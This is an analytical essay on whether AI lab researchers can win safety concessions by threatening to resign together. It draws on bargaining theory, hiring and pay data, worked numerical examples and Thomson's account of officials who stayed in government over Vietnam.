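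In 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was "very significant" that AI workers had realised their technology has political effects, and pointed to the actions of employees at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. He was speaking in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good.

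After Timnit Gebru left Google, Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker suggested in Wired that technology workers should consider forming unions. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises their article and adds that AI workers could organise to demand changes because their specialised skills are hard to replace. This comes close to a joint threat, because a union can credibly say that many people will stop work together. But the proposal was meant to counter harm that automated systems were already doing, and it was addressed to people already in those jobs.

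Other writers doubted that staff could do much alone. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper on corporate governance that treats workers as one of nine groups with influence over AI companies. The paper finds that the best results often come when several groups act together. On facial recognition, for example, research by non-profits encouraged both workers and investors to press companies. If that is right, scarcity explains only part of what staff achieved, and a threat to leave would have less effect in a dispute that outsiders knew nothing about.

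### Reasons for joining a lab

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities. Its *Anonymous advice* contains the 11 replies, which differ sharply.

Most contributors who saw value in influencing labs from within relied on persuasion and culture. One thought much of the benefit of safety researchers came from their influence on the norms of their field and organisations, more than from their research. Another expected that more like-minded people in a lab would help build the political will to deal with safety, but would recommend taking a capabilities job for that purpose only if it was very senior. A third wanted staff to build good faith between the largest labs, so that those labs could agree on norms and stop smaller ones from acting rashly.

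The contributor who came closest to discussing bargaining called employees part of the "conscience" of an organisation. The contributor advised them to spend at least 95% of their working time on doing their jobs well, since criticism is far more powerful from a high performer, and the rest on asking about the company's decisions and objecting when they are unhappy. They were also advised to avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it hard to leave. An employee who did all this would be in a position to threaten resignation, because her employer would want to keep her and she would be able to go. But the contributor recommended staying free to leave because people might want to switch to more useful work, and did not mention using that freedom to put pressure on managers.

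None of the 11 contributors proposed that staff should threaten to resign together, and few other people in the debate about AI risk stated the idea outright before 2023. Liz Fong-Jones had tried something similar at Google in 2018, but over a search engine rather than AI risk. The nearest proposals were for people to refuse the work altogether. One contributor to 80,000 Hours said it would be good for the culture if all conscientious people refused to work on capabilities until there was a better plan for making AI safe. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts in December 2022, Katja Grace considered the possibility that researchers might agree not to develop certain systems while those systems posed catastrophic risks. Such a boycott deprives labs of recruits, but it gives a lab a reason to change only if the people who refuse also say what would bring them back.

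A separate reason for joining a lab was to be present at a critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a later forum post that advises against joining, describes the argument that as research becomes more secretive and labs use more unreleased models internally, outsiders will find it harder to tell when a dangerous point has arrived, so it may be useful to have someone inside who can raise the alarm. The post's author sympathised but had doubts. Other sceptics asked when insiders would ever act, if they could always wait for a clearer sign of danger. The case for having someone inside doesn't depend on staff being scarce, because even an employee who is very easy to replace can raise the alarm if they have access to the facts and the nerve to reveal them.

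### Objections and replies

The most direct objection was that a person who joins a lab speeds up the work she is worried about. One contributor to 80,000 Hours thought this effect completely outweighed any cultural influence on colleagues. Others replied that one more person hardly matters. One noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so an extra researcher would add 1/6,000 to that number. He or she added that billions of dollars were already going into capabilities work.

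That reply undermines the claim that staff have bargaining power, because a lab that would hardly notice a researcher joining has little reason to make concessions to keep her. Another contributor argued that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for a large share of progress, which would give them plenty of leverage but also make their joining more harmful. Staff might partly avoid this conflict, since a new recruit may add little compared with the next candidate and still be hard to replace three years later, when colleagues depend on what she knows. A group can also have leverage that none of its members has alone, though its combined contribution to capabilities is then large as well.

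A second worry was that staff would come to share their employer's view. One contributor had noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and guessed that this was largely because of motivated reasoning and conformity. Another could imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there, and ending up agreeing that the risk was overblown without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. The suggested remedies were to keep friends who worry about AI risk, keep reading about it, and spend part of a career outside the labs.

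Selection may explain some of this. AI Impacts' response to *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* compares AI safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner fossil fuels and assume that the world will go on using them. Safety researchers believe that AI is extremely important, so it is not surprising that many work for AI companies or found them. In either case, a threat to leave becomes less likely. If people also change their views over time, they may stop wanting to use their leverage at about the time they become senior enough to have some.

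Scott Alexander raised a different problem in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), the essay to which AI Impacts was responding. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, either because their leaders were persuaded or because their employees "grumbled and quit", he thought the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. Using invented dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044, but he admitted that a longer delay might be worth having. He also feared that open hostility would cost safety researchers their funding, their access to the latest models and the goodwill of other AI researchers.

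Grace restated this case before answering it. In response to the fear of a hostile reaction, she agreed that the people who control AI development might punish those who pushed for slower progress, but argued that this would not make the push a betrayal. Her point seems right, though it would not reduce any punishment.

Alexander's argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow a lab down by threatening to leave. Staff who accept it have a reason not to carry out the threat, and managers who know that will lower their estimate of p. Even if the threat worked, a careful lab that slowed down to keep its staff would fall behind, just as it would if they left. The argument has much less force against demands that take a lab little time to meet, such as better information security or protection for whistleblowers.

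80,000 Hours later became more cautious in its career advice. In June 2023, it still listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the benefits of working there. It revised this advice in May 2024, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024), because the events of the past year had made it more concerned about work at these companies. It still thought that some people should take such jobs, depending on the role and the company.

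### Candidates who hold an offer

A later version of the argument holds that people can apply pressure before they start work. An offer shows that the lab wants the candidate, who can ask for a properly staffed alignment team, a public safety plan, a whistleblower protection policy, or stronger information security before accepting. A candidate has no unvested equity in the lab and often has another offer, so managers have good reason to believe that she might go elsewhere, and p is fairly high even if she asks very politely.

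L is small, though, because the lab would lose only the difference between this candidate and the next one. The candidate might get a clear answer about a policy or a small change that managers were already considering, but is very unlikely to get a new board structure. The evidence that the tactic works is anecdotal. A lab employee who recommends it has seen candidates win concessions and has heard from recruiters that such requests affect a lab's strategy, but does not identify the labs or the concessions.

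The effect could be larger if many candidates declined for the same reason. Recruiters have to explain to their managers why they failed to hire someone, and a candidate who says why she turned the job down supplies the information that, in Hirschman's account, exit usually lacks. Candidates don't need to organise or trust one another for this to work, since the lab can count the refusals. But people who act separately will often ask for different things, and a candidate who accepts because of a promise gives up her other offer when she signs. She then has little leverage if the lab doesn't keep the promise, so she would do better to ask for something it can deliver before she starts.

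## Why scarce researchers are costly to lose

A lab's current researchers are harder to replace than job candidates because they know things about its work that no applicant knows. The lab's loss if n people leave together, L(n), depends on what those people know, who else knows it, and how many qualified people are looking for work.

### What goes when people go

The most obvious loss is time, because a departing researcher's work slows down until someone else learns it. Axios reported that Google's release of Gemini 3.5 Pro slipped in 2026 partly because of departures and low morale, as cited in 万 (2026), *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*. Nobody outside Google can say how much of the delay came from the departures alone.

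A lab needs longer to replace a researcher's know-how than her labour. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese job market, explains that companies poach researchers to get their "recipes": how large to make a model, how to mix the data, which training route to take and which tricks matter. Researchers learn most of this from failed experiments. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, so a researcher who remembers what failed saves her employer a lot of money. A lab keeps a recipe if one of the five people who know it leaves, but if all five leave, it may have to pay for the experiments again.

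Labs also have to find replacements, and they already put a lot of effort into recruiting. HR and recruiting staff make up 9.2% of the workforce at six frontier labs, a higher share than at the largest technology companies, according to SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks hiring. One departure can also lead to others. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. In August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior researchers to found a start-up (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Managers estimating the loss from one resignation should therefore count the people likely to follow.

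Investors react too, and by 万's account Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than a trillion yuan of market value (well over $100 billion) on the news about Dean. A one-day fall in the share price is a poor measure of lasting damage and probably reflects fame as much as skill. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing names the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Losing forty researchers unknown to investors might delay a model far more than losing one celebrity, with less effect on the share price.

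Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said that money and other resources were easy to get and that an unstable team was his biggest risk. Yet DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model marks ten core researchers among its nearly 300 authors as having left, and the lab finished the model anyway. The departures were spread over many months, which presumably gave DeepSeek time to adjust that a joint resignation would not.

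### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people are training a lab's next model, that each day of delay costs the lab $10 million, and that delay is its only loss. If one person leaves, her colleagues take over her work and the project slips by two days. If ten leave together, some jobs have nobody left who has done them before, and the project slips by five weeks. If 40 leave, the rest have to hire and train replacements and repeat old experiments, and the project slips by 300 days. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that the delay grows faster than the number of people who leave.

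| People who leave | Delay | Delay per person | L(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 2 days | $20 million |
| 10 | 35 days | 3.5 days | $350 million |
| 40 | 300 days | 7.5 days | $3 billion |

If managers are certain that the group will leave, p is 1 and the lab should accept any demand that costs it less than L(n). The last column also gives the upper limit on what each group could win. If the demand is for a delay, the value of a day cancels out. One person could win a delay of just under two days, ten people just under five weeks, and 40 people nearly ten months. If the same 40 people left one at a time, and the lab recovered from each departure before the next, it would lose only 80 days.

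Now suppose that staff want three more months of safety testing before the release, so D is 90 days. Ten people can't win this even if managers are certain they will leave. Forty people can win it if managers put the chance of departure above 0.3. If the delay rises linearly between ten and 40 departures, 17 people could win if managers were certain they would leave, but the threat would fail if one of them dropped out.

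A figure of $10 million a day seems reasonable. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $220 million a day. Most of those machines would have other work to do, but if a team's departure left only 5% of them idle, the waste would be $11 million a day. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a loss of $3 billion, though its managers would still want to avoid it.

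The loss per person can't keep rising, because once a project has stopped, further departures hardly add to the delay. A large company can also move people from other projects, which would make the loss from 40 departures smaller than in the example. Google could do this more easily than a lab that trains one model at a time.

### When a group is worth more than its members

In *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, Stole and Zwiebel (1996) model pay negotiations at a firm that cannot hold its employees to an agreed wage or keep them from quitting. The firm negotiates with each employee separately, and the two split the gains from agreeing equally. If they fail to agree, the employee leaves and the firm has to renegotiate with everyone who remains.

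*Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, an earlier draft by Stole and Zwiebel (1993), uses an example to show when employees gain by bargaining together. Two employees produce 6 units of output together, and neither could earn anything elsewhere. In the first version, they can largely cover for each other, so either would produce 4 units alone. In the second, they depend on each other, so either would produce only 2 units alone.

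If the two employees can cover for each other, one working alone would produce 4 and split it equally with the firm, leaving the firm with 2. When both work at a wage of w, they produce 6 and the firm keeps 6 − 2w. Keeping the second employee therefore gains the firm 4 − 2w and gains that employee w. An equal split means that 4 − 2w = w, so w is 4/3 and the two employees earn about 2.67 in total. If they bargain as one unit, the firm has no output without them, so they get half of 6, which is 3. When each depends on the other, the same method gives them a total of about 3.33 if they bargain separately and 3 if they bargain together.

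| | They can cover for each other | Each depends on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost if one leaves | 2 | 4 |
| Output lost if both leave | 6 | 6 |
| Total pay, bargaining separately | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Total pay, bargaining together | 3 | 3 |

When the employees can cover for each other, the firm loses 6 if both leave, more than twice the 2 it loses if one leaves. Each has little leverage alone because the other could do most of her work, and a joint threat removes that cover. When each depends on the other, either departure alone causes most of the loss, so combining leaves them slightly worse off. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, likewise concluded that two groups of workers form a joint union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements.

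In *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018) found a mistake in the 1996 analysis. If the firm bargains with its employees in a fixed order, as Stole and Zwiebel assumed in one part of their paper, those who bargain early get more than those who bargain late. But they confirmed that the equal division used in the example is stable, and described a different order of bargaining that leads to it.

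Most researchers at a lab probably resemble the employees who can cover for each other. Colleagues can take over one person's experiments but not 40 people's, so the delay per person in the worked example rises as more people leave. No one can cover for an engineer who alone knows how to keep a huge training run from crashing. She may do better by negotiating her own pay than by joining a group, although the group would gain a great deal from having her.

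The models are about pay, though, which a firm can divide among its staff. A lab either delays an AI model or doesn't, and everyone who wanted the delay gets it. An engineer whose departure would cost the lab more than D could win the delay alone if she were willing to use her leverage on safety instead of a raise. Staff who are easy to cover for have to act together to push the loss above D.

Managers can also reduce L(n) in advance. In Stole and Zwiebel's model, firms hire more people than they otherwise would, because a spare employee weakens everyone else's bargaining position. In one example, a firm produces 6 with one worker and 7 with two, and a worker could earn 2 elsewhere. At a fixed wage of 2, the firm would hire one worker. If it has to bargain, it pays a lone worker 4 and keeps 2, but it pays two workers 7/3 each and keeps 7/3. So it hires the second worker, even though she adds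 only 1 to output and is paid 7/3. Labs have other reasons to hire, but each extra person who can run a training job makes a single resignation less damaging. Written records and training people in each other's jobs do the same, as would AI systems able to take over some of the research. A spare researcher gives the lab little protection against a joint threat if she joins it.

### How scarce the researchers are

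Belfield cited estimates from around 2019 that put the number of AI specialists worldwide between 22,400 and 300,000. The estimates probably varied so much because the people counting disagreed about who qualified. Even 22,400 is a large pool for a lab that needs to replace one competent engineer.

Experience of building a leading model is much rarer. In the Brookings commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist recalled an accomplished AI technologist saying that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to do it, and added that the number had since grown. In 2026 a headhunter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training a model. Both figures are impressions from people in the industry, and the headhunter makes money from scarcity. For comparison, the data firm Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced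 engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026, according to Nolan. So many thousands of people do this kind of work, but perhaps a few hundred have led it. Losing 40 of those few hundred could stop a lab's next model, while a lab that lost 40 of the others might replace them within months.

Figures on retention and hiring show how often people at each lab actually leave:

| Lab | Still employed after two years (2025 report) | People hired per person who left |
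|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The retention rates come from SignalFire (2025) and, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so they mostly describe the period before Meta's recruitment drive of summer 2025. The hiring ratios are Zeki's, as reported by Nolan, and depend on which jobs are included. For engineers, SignalFire counted two joining Meta for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

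The ratios also depend heavily on growth, because a lab that is doubling in size will have many more arrivals than departures even if a lot of people leave. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If those growth rates held in the year the ratios cover, Anthropic lost about 7% of the staff it started that year with and OpenAI about 21%. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2, but the lab was still growing.

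A lab can lose a fifth of its researchers in a year and keep operating, as long as they leave gradually and it keeps hiring. Sudden losses provoke a stronger reaction. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that when Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI within two weeks, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote an internal memo comparing the hiring to a burglary.

### What high pay shows

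Pay has risen quickly. In 2024 experienced researchers reportedly received packages of up to $10 million (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). By August 2026 钟 was citing foreign reports of up to $300 million over four years for the top researchers, average stock pay of about $1.5 million at OpenAI, and $500,000 to $2 million a year for senior researchers at DeepMind. 钟 warns that some circulating figures are inflated. Meta's chief technology officer and some of its hires have denied stories of $100 million signing bonuses.

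Labs would not pay this much if they could easily find equally good people for less. High pay is therefore good evidence that these researchers are scarce, and it also shows that they have other offers. But it is weaker evidence about L, because a lab that loses a researcher also stops paying her. If she contributes $10 million a year and earns $9 million, her departure costs the lab $1 million a year plus the disruption. Fierce bidding can push her pay so close to her contribution that the lab loses little when she leaves. But her pay does not reflect the extra damage if 39 colleagues leave on the same day, so a group can still have leverage even when each member is paid about as much as she contributes.

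Pay doesn't always keep researchers. According to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), Google spent about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and he left for OpenAI less than two years later. The price presumably covered more than his own work, since he had founded the start-up Character.AI after leaving Google.

Some labs refuse to bid. According to OODA Loop, Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway. A raise for one person gives her colleagues a reason to ask for the same, so D can be much larger than the raise. A safety demand avoids this problem because it already applies to the whole lab.

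High pay may also change who works at a lab. By August 2026 Amodei was warning staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). These recruits would be just as hard to replace as the others, but they are probably less willing to risk their pay over safety. A lab can therefore have a high L for researchers in general while fewer of them are prepared to threaten to resign over safety.

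### Borrowed leverage

Nearly all this evidence concerns people who make models more capable. Some people who worry about AI risk think safety staff have little leverage of their own, because investors don't much care about the results of safety research and labs pay for it largely to keep their best capabilities researchers happy, many of whom care about safety. On this view, the leverage of safety staff comes from the lab's fear of losing those researchers.

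Safety staff can have a lot of leverage if capabilities researchers might follow them out. Suppose that ten safety staff threaten to leave the lab in the worked example, and that their departure alone would not delay the model. If managers see a one in five chance that 40 capabilities researchers would follow, which would cost the lab $3 billion, the expected loss is $600 million. That is more than the lab would lose if ten capabilities researchers left and nobody followed. But the safety staff don't control the chance that others follow. If their colleagues lose interest in safety, or come to think that the lab is handling it well enough, that chance might drop to one in 50 and the expected loss to $60 million.

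Events at OpenAI in 2024 fit this view quite well. Lazzaro recounts that OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, less than a year after setting it up, when both its leaders resigned. OpenAI had described the team as vital but never gave it the resources it had promised. A company that thought losing these people would harm it badly would probably have treated them better.

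The usual reply is that managers who look only at the next model underestimate what safety staff do for recruitment, reputation and relations with regulators. On recruitment, Lazzaro argues that skilled people will go elsewhere if they think their company is on a dangerous path. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders who resigned, moved to Anthropic to do almost the same job. Moves between labs seem to support Lazzaro's argument. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. However, Anthropic was also a fast-growing start-up whose shares might become very valuable, so the ratios can't show how many people moved because of safety. SignalFire's researchers, quoted by TechRepublic, expected some movement to Anthropic because it was that kind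 of start-up, though the size of the flow surprised them.

The evidence on reputation is also mixed. Nolan reported that Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a company that says this would find it awkward to lose the people who work on those risks. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't expect a reputation for caution to impress shareholders much. That reputation may matter more to recruits and some customers.

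Mandatory safety tests could give safety staff leverage of their own. If a law or a large customer requires tests before a release, the lab can't ship the model until someone has run them, so losing the testers delays it just as losing the engineers would. But a lab could satisfy a loose requirement by hiring a contractor or asking engineers from another team to fill in the forms. Safety staff would be as hard to replace as the engineers if the requirement were strict and only a few people knew how to run the tests.

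### Where the leavers go

A lab loses more when its researchers join a rival than when they retire, because the rival gains what they know. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan. A team can also move together, as OpenAI's staff could have done in November 2023, when Microsoft offered them jobs. The rival would then get a group that already works well together and keeps most of its shared knowledge.

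But losing researchers can set one lab back without delaying the field. Suppose that the lab in the worked example would finish its model in 300 days and its closest rival would finish a similar one in 360. If 40 people leave the lab and stop working on AI, the lab needs 600 days, so the rival finishes first and the world gets such a model 60 days later than if they had stayed. If the 40 join the rival instead and save it 80 days, the rival finishes on day 280, 20 days earlier than the world would have had the model if nobody had moved. The lab they left, which had been 60 days ahead of the rival, is then 320 days behind it.

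Researchers who change companies also spread methods. 智能涌现 compares them to star chefs whose recipes soon reach every restaurant in town, so that no restaurant stays ahead for long and the cooking gets better everywhere. Zhou Chang, who had led some of Alibaba's work on models that handle images as well as text, joined ByteDance in 2024, and the company then made rapid progress in the same area. Some people pass on their team's methods in job interviews, before they have resigned.

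People who leave to found a new lab may become competitors of their former employer. Anthropic's founders, for example, had left OpenAI because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. The employer can sometimes recover part of its loss. After failing to persuade Dean's group to stay, Google planned to invest in their start-up and sell it cloud services, according to 万.

Staff who want to slow AI down have the most leverage when they threaten to join the lab's closest rival, but if the lab refuses and they carry out the threat, they may speed up the work they are worried about. Leaving the field is safer, but the lab has less to fear from it and the staff give up far more. This is less of a problem for people who mainly care about how a lab behaves, since they can move to a rival they think is more careful. They need to be right that the rival is more careful, and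 that it will stay careful once it is ahead.

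## When a threat to resign is believed

Forty researchers whose departure could cost a lab $3 billion gain no influence by threatening to resign if its managers are sure they will stay. In the concession condition, p is the managers' estimate of the chance that the researchers will leave. Managers know a lot about what ties staff to the lab, since the lab grants their shares and sponsors their visas. They know much less about how strongly each person objects to the lab's plans, so p is always partly a guess.

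### The last step decides

Staff first make a demand and say they will leave if the lab refuses. Managers then accept or refuse. If they refuse, the staff leave or stay.

In the example below, the lab would lose 100 by accepting the staff's demand and 500 if the staff left. The two versions differ only in how bad it would be for the staff to stay after a refusal.

| Outcome | Lab | Staff, version A | Staff, version B |
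|---|---|---|---|
| Lab accepts | −100 | +10 | +10 |
| Lab refuses, staff leave | −500 | −3 | −3 |
| Lab refuses, staff stay | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The staff move last, so the managers have to predict what the staff would do after a refusal. In version A, the staff would lose 2 by staying and 3 by leaving, so they would stay. Managers who know this refuse and lose nothing. In version B, the staff would leave, so the managers would lose 500 by refusing and 100 by accepting, and they accept. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* applies the same backward reasoning to a citizen and a government.

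A threat to resign is believable only if staff would still rather leave after the lab refuses their demand, however angry they were when they made it. Oddly, staff also do better when staying is worse for them. They end up with 10 in version B but lose 2 in version A.

### What a researcher compares

Suppose a researcher has asked for a longer safety test and her lab has refused. The table shows what she would lose and gain by leaving. Her influence, her part in the work and the public effect have no market price, so their figures are the sums she would pay to get or keep them.

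| Lost by leaving | | Gained by leaving | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | $3.0 million | No further part in work she thinks is dangerous | $1.2 million |
| Six months' salary | $0.3 million | Public effect of her departure | $0.5 million |
| Influence over later decisions | $1.0 million | Shares and bonus from her next employer | $2.0 million |
| Total | $4.3 million | Total | $3.7 million |

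She would be $0.6 million worse off, so she stays.

From the table, the managers can estimate only the money she would lose, which is about $1.3 million (her equity and salary minus what the next employer would pay). They don't know how she weighs the rest. Suppose they think her other reasons for leaving, minus the influence she would lose, could be worth anything from −$1 million to $3 million, with every value equally likely. She leaves if the true value is above $1.3 million, which covers 1.7 of the 4 million in the range, so p is 0.425. Suppose also that her departure would delay the next model by two days, at $10 million a day, and that her demand would cost the lab $10 million. The break-even chance is then 0.5, which is higher than p, so the managers refuse.

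A month later, $1 million of her equity vests. Leaving would now cost her only $0.3 million, so p rises to 0.675 and the same managers accept the same demand. If she had instead threatened, before the vesting date, to leave for a non-profit that offered no shares or bonus, leaving would have cost her $3.3 million. That is more than the managers think any principle is worth to her, so p would have been zero. In this example, the managers believe her threat only if she might join a rival.

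Managers could also keep her by paying her more. If the rival raised its offer to $2.8 million, she would be $0.2 million better off leaving, and the lab could keep her by giving her slightly more than that in extra shares. Keeping 40 people in her position would cost a little over $8 million. A three-month delay would cost $900 million, so the lab would pay them and release the model on time. Demands for matching raises would hardly change that decision. To win a change of policy, staff need to object so strongly that paying them to stay would cost more than meeting their demand.

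### Making it worse to stay

The staff in version B won because staying had become so unattractive, and people can sometimes make it so on purpose. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. He considered threats that nobody would want to carry out, such as a costly strike over a few cents an hour. A union has no reason to begin such a strike once the employer has refused. But before the employer decides, the union has a reason to commit itself to striking if refused, because it won't have to strike if the threat works.

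In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The researcher could similarly deposit $1 million with a third party, who would give it away if she stayed after the lab crossed her red line. Leaving would then be $0.4 million better for her than staying.

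Schelling saw that the seller can undo such a bet by offering the third party a small payment to release the buyer. A lab could undo the researcher's bet even more simply by promising her an extra $1 million if she stays.

People more often pledge their reputation. Schelling pointed out that this requires publicity, because others have to know both what someone promised and what happened. A red line that a researcher mentions only to her boss therefore binds her very little. The red line that Google engineer Vinesh Kannan wrote down may have helped him to leave, but it could not have influenced managers unless they had seen it. Much of what worries safety staff also happens in private. Outsiders who cannot tell whether a lab skipped a test also cannot tell whether an employee who stayed broke her promise to resign over it.

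The wording of a threat also affects whether it is believed. Schelling described how one side can release the other from a commitment by showing that the commitment doesn't apply, or by confusing everyone about what would satisfy it. If a researcher promises to leave over "inadequate" testing, managers will argue at length that the testing was adequate. Schelling also thought that it is easier to stand firm on a principle than on an exact quantity, which has no natural stopping place. Managers can answer a demand for 90 days of testing with an offer of 80, and it would seem silly to resign over ten days. They would find it harder to propose a compromise if the demand were that outsiders test every model before its release.

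Managers can commit themselves too. According to Schelling, the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it, as Google did when it began Project Maven without telling most of its staff. A lab can also sign a contract it can't cancel, or announce that it never changes policy under pressure. If the staff have also committed themselves to resigning, they leave, even though both sides might have preferred a compromise.

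### Wanting influence weakens the threat

The more the researcher values influence, the stronger her reasons for leaving have to be, which makes her threat to resign less believable. If she valued influence at $0.2 million instead of $1 million, she would leave.

This is a serious problem for the argument that worried people should join labs, because a lab has least reason to believe threats to leave from the people most likely to want it to change its behaviour. Someone who takes a job to gain inside influence presumably values that influence highly, and managers can work this out. If they learned that the researcher had joined for this reason, they might lower their whole range of estimates by $1 million, and p would fall from 0.425 to 0.175.

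Two replies have some force. The first is that what matters is the influence she would still have after a refusal, and a refusal is evidence that she has less than she thought. If she cut her estimate of its value from $1 million to $0.3 million, she would be slightly better off leaving. Managers therefore have a reason to refuse gently, for example by promising to consult her earlier next time. The second reply is that much of her influence may come from the fear that she will leave. If she threatens to leave and then stays, she will lose that influence, because managers will ignore her next threat.

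People are good at finding reasons to hope. An employee who likes her colleagues and is about to receive a large block of shares will find it easy to believe that she can change the lab's next decision, even after failing to change earlier ones.

### The officials who stayed over Vietnam

In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968) described this trap among American officials. He worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States became more deeply involved in the war. Many of his colleagues had doubts, and he wanted to explain why they did not object more loudly or resign.

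Thomson blamed what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most important asset was his effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections, and he could damage it by opposing the main line of policy too often. So he kept quiet on one issue to preserve his influence for the next, where he faced the same calculation. Thomson thought staying was easy to rationalise, because an official might prevent a few bad things from inside and would lose even that small chance by leaving. Ministers in a parliamentary system can return to the back benches when they resign, but American officials had no equivalent position to return to, so in the terms of the game they had a poor outside option.

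Their superiors also made dissent comfortable. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. He periodically argued against escalation, and Thomson assumed that this left Ball feeling good for having fought and the others for having listened. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

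The doubters even helped promote the war. They seemed best suited to deal with the critics because they understood them, and one of Thomson's senior colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman drew on Thomson's article to argue that a dissenter who accepts a recognised role gives up his greatest strength, the possibility of resigning in protest. Colleagues can predict what he will say and discount it in advance. They also assume that he will be back at the next meeting, so they put p, the probability that he resigns, close to zero.

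Hirschman added a reason why such people find it harder to leave as things get worse. Someone who stops buying a bad product no longer suffers from it, but an official who resigns over a disastrous war still lives in the country that is fighting it. The more dangerous the policy becomes, the more important it seems to have somebody sensible inside. Similarly, a researcher who fears an AI catastrophe would be exposed to it wherever she worked. As the danger grows, she may feel worse about contributing to it, but she will also value her influence over the next decision more, so a more serious red line does not necessarily make her threat to resign more believable.

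Thomson was writing from memory about a group he had belonged to, and nobody can know what a wave of resignations in 1965 would have done. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. His account is good evidence that people stay for the sake of influence and that their superiors encourage this, but much weaker evidence that they would have achieved more by resigning.

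### Who takes over when careful people leave

The usual objection to resigning is that someone less worried will take the job. Thomson saw this happen as the war became more important. Pessimistic specialists gave way to what he called "can-do guys", who were loyal and energetic but lacked expertise.

The objection is closely related to the problem of influence, because a researcher's influence is the difference between what the lab does with her and what it would do with her replacement. A careless successor would therefore increase the influence she has by staying. If she has already counted this when comparing staying with leaving, she shouldn't count it again.

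The worry about less careful successors also applies only if the threat fails, since a lab that gives way keeps its careful staff. Suppose a researcher thinks that the concession would do 10 units of good and that a less careful successor would do 4 units of harm. If she is certain to leave after a refusal, the threat is worth making if its chance of success is above 4/14, or about 0.29. A group with a good chance of winning can therefore accept the risk of careless successors, while a lone employee with little chance probably shouldn't. After a refusal, however, she can no longer gain the 10 units, and leaving would still do 4 units of harm. Managers who know that she thinks this way will expect her to stay.

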